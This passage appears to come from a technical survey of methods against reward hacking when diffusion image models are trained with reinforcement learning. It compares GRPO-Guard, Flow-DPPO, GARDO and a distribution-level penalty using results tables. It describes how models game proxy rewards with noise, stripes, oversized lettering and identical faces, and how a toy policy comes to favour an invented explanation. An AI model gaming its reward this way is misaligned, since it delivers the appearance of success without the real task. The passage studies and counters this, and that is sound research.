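| GenEval | whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position | noise, blurred backgrounds, ripples along edges |
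| Text rendering | whether software can read the requested words in the picture | lettering that takes up more and more of the picture, scenes without detail |
| PickScore | a network's prediction of which picture people prefer | nearly identical faces from different starting noise, distorted bodies |

Some models also covered their pictures with horizontal and vertical stripes. In a model that had hacked its reward, Wang and colleagues found that the first steps of generation already set a simple layout with little besides the main subjects, and that the last steps left noise in the picture instead of refining it.

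Researchers usually measure image quality with other networks that predict human preferences. Wang and colleagues combined the scores from three such networks into one number, set to 1 for the model before reward training. Neither method they compared used a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Model and reward | Reward before training | Reward, usual clipping | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, usual clipping | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
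|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1, text | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached about the same reward as the usual clipping and lost less quality. It also used a lower learning rate, so the corrected ratio may not explain the whole difference. The first row still shows an 11% loss of quality, and the researchers acknowledge that better clipping cannot fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

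The PickScore row gives reason to doubt the quality measure. With the usual clipping, measured quality rose by 16% in the same experiment that produced the identical faces and distorted bodies. Networks trained on similar preference data can miss the same flaws as PickScore, and a network that scores one picture at a time cannot detect that all the pictures look alike.

Wang and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare 100 pairs of pictures for the GenEval and text tasks. They preferred GRPO-Guard's pictures for image quality and overall quality. This is direct evidence that the usual clipping had harmed the pictures, though the sample is small. The results for the remaining methods are all automatic scores.

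### Flow-DPPO's experiments

Flow-DPPO uses the same rule as DPPO for text, but computes the divergence exactly instead of estimating it. Ping and colleagues trained several models on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, either alone or with three quality scores. CPS in the table is a sampler that adds less surplus noise than Flow-GRPO's. The figures are percentages on 800 test prompts.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5, one reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5, four rewards | FLUX.2, one reward | FLUX.2, four rewards |
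|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 39.9 | 84.5 | 46.8 |
| Flow-GRPO's clipping with CPS | 74.8 | 44.6 | 82.7 | 47.1 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 47.8 | 82.8 | 49.0 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 48.1 | 85.1 | 57.7 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 51.6 | 92.6 | 55.2 |

The better of the two Flow-DPPO versions does best in three columns, and GRPO-Guard does best in the first. With the same sampler, Flow-DPPO always did better than Flow-GRPO's clipping. It usually stayed closer to the original model too, but on FLUX.2 with one reward and the CPS sampler, it ended nearly three times as far away as clipping did.

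They also scored images generated from prompts unlike those in training. With one reward, GRPO-Guard lowered FLUX.2's score on HPSv2, a preference network, from 0.230 to 0.167, while Flow-DPPO raised it to 0.285. GRPO-Guard did well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so no single method looks safe for every model.

When the researchers used each batch for two updates instead of one, so that its samples went stale, the ratio-clipping methods stalled or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. When they blocked every update beyond the trust-region threshold, including those that would have brought the policy back, training collapsed. A penalty for moving away from the original model was still useful. With four rewards on FLUX.2, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of the quality scores and raised the final GenEval2 score.

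### GARDO: a penalty on suspicious images

He et al. start from the closed form of the optimal policy and argue that only images with a misleading reward need a penalty. For each image, their method, GARDO, computes the share of the batch that scores lower on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the proxy reward is misleading, and GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences. It also resets the reference model to the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of updates.

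Suppose a perfect detector lets the penalty apply only to the invented explanation in the three-answer programming example. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the invented explanation 7% of the time and the partial fix 93%, whereas the ordinary penalty leaves the invented explanation at 27%. At $\beta=0.5$, however, the policy gives the invented explanation every time, so even a perfect detector needs a large enough coefficient. The vague reply disappears at both settings because nothing penalises abandoning it, so the selective penalty doesn't protect variety as the ordinary penalty does.

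GARDO compensates with a third component, which multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group, as measured by an image-recognition network. Below-average images get no bonus, so that bad pictures aren't rewarded for being strange. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Quality is the score from HPSv3, a preference network that GARDO does not use in training, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

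| Method | Text reward | Quality | Diversity | GenEval reward | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

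The ordinary penalty prevented the loss of quality and most of the loss of diversity, but reward rose more slowly. GARDO nearly matched the reward of unpenalised training and kept most of the quality. On GenEval, quality still ended slightly below the original model's with GARDO and above it with the ordinary penalty. The run with the ordinary penalty also omitted a rescaling of rewards within each group, and this omission slightly reduces hacking by itself. GARDO's diversity on GenEval exceeded the original model's, but its training had rewarded a closely related quantity.

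He and colleagues also tested whether GARDO could teach a model something it originally could not do. They trained on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO raised this to 28% without a penalty but only 9% with $\beta=0.04$, and GARDO raised it to 38%. The strong penalty towards a weak reference model limited how well GRPO learned a real skill, as the theory predicts for good but rare outputs.

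### A penalty on the distribution of images

Passaro and colleagues, in work from October 2026, keep a penalty on the velocity for stability and add a term that depends on the finished images. In their main version, each image $y$ receives an extra reward of

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{dist}(y,y')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\mathrm{dist}(y,y')\big]\Big).$$

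The first average rewards an image for differing from the policy's other images, and the second penalises it for differing from the reference model's. Together they are the gradient of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. It compares only the distributions of images and is zero only when they are equal, so a change of path that leaves the images unchanged adds no penalty. A second version compares the mean and covariance of image features (the Fréchet distance), and a third rewards only diversity, as measured by a network called DreamSim.

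The optimal policy is still the reference model reweighted by an exponential, but the exponent now includes the extra reward, which depends on the policy. In the three-answer example, if every pair of different answers is equally far apart, $\beta=0.5$, and the diversity version subtracts twice an answer's own probability from its reward, the probability of the invented explanation falls from 91% to 64%. The term penalizes answers for being common, so it would restrain a good answer as much as an equally common hack.

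The experiments compared models at the same reward because hacking gets worse as training continues. For every prompt, the researchers generated 64 images and measured drift as the Fréchet distance between them and 64 images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first row uses the velocity penalty alone, with the coefficient that worked best among those reaching a reward of 0.96.

| Added term | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | Text drift | Text diversity |
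|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DreamSim diversity | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

All three versions match or improve on the velocity penalty. Raising the velocity coefficient did not reproduce the gains, because all three runs then failed to reach the reward. The headline 29% improvement in diversity comes from the version that was rewarded for DreamSim diversity during training, although the test used a different part of that network. The main version, which uses no such network, improved diversity by 13% on GenEval and 3% on text. Each version adds 3–9% to the time per training step.

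The original model's diversity was 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts. Even the most diverse version lost about a quarter of that diversity on GenEval and an eighth on the text prompts.
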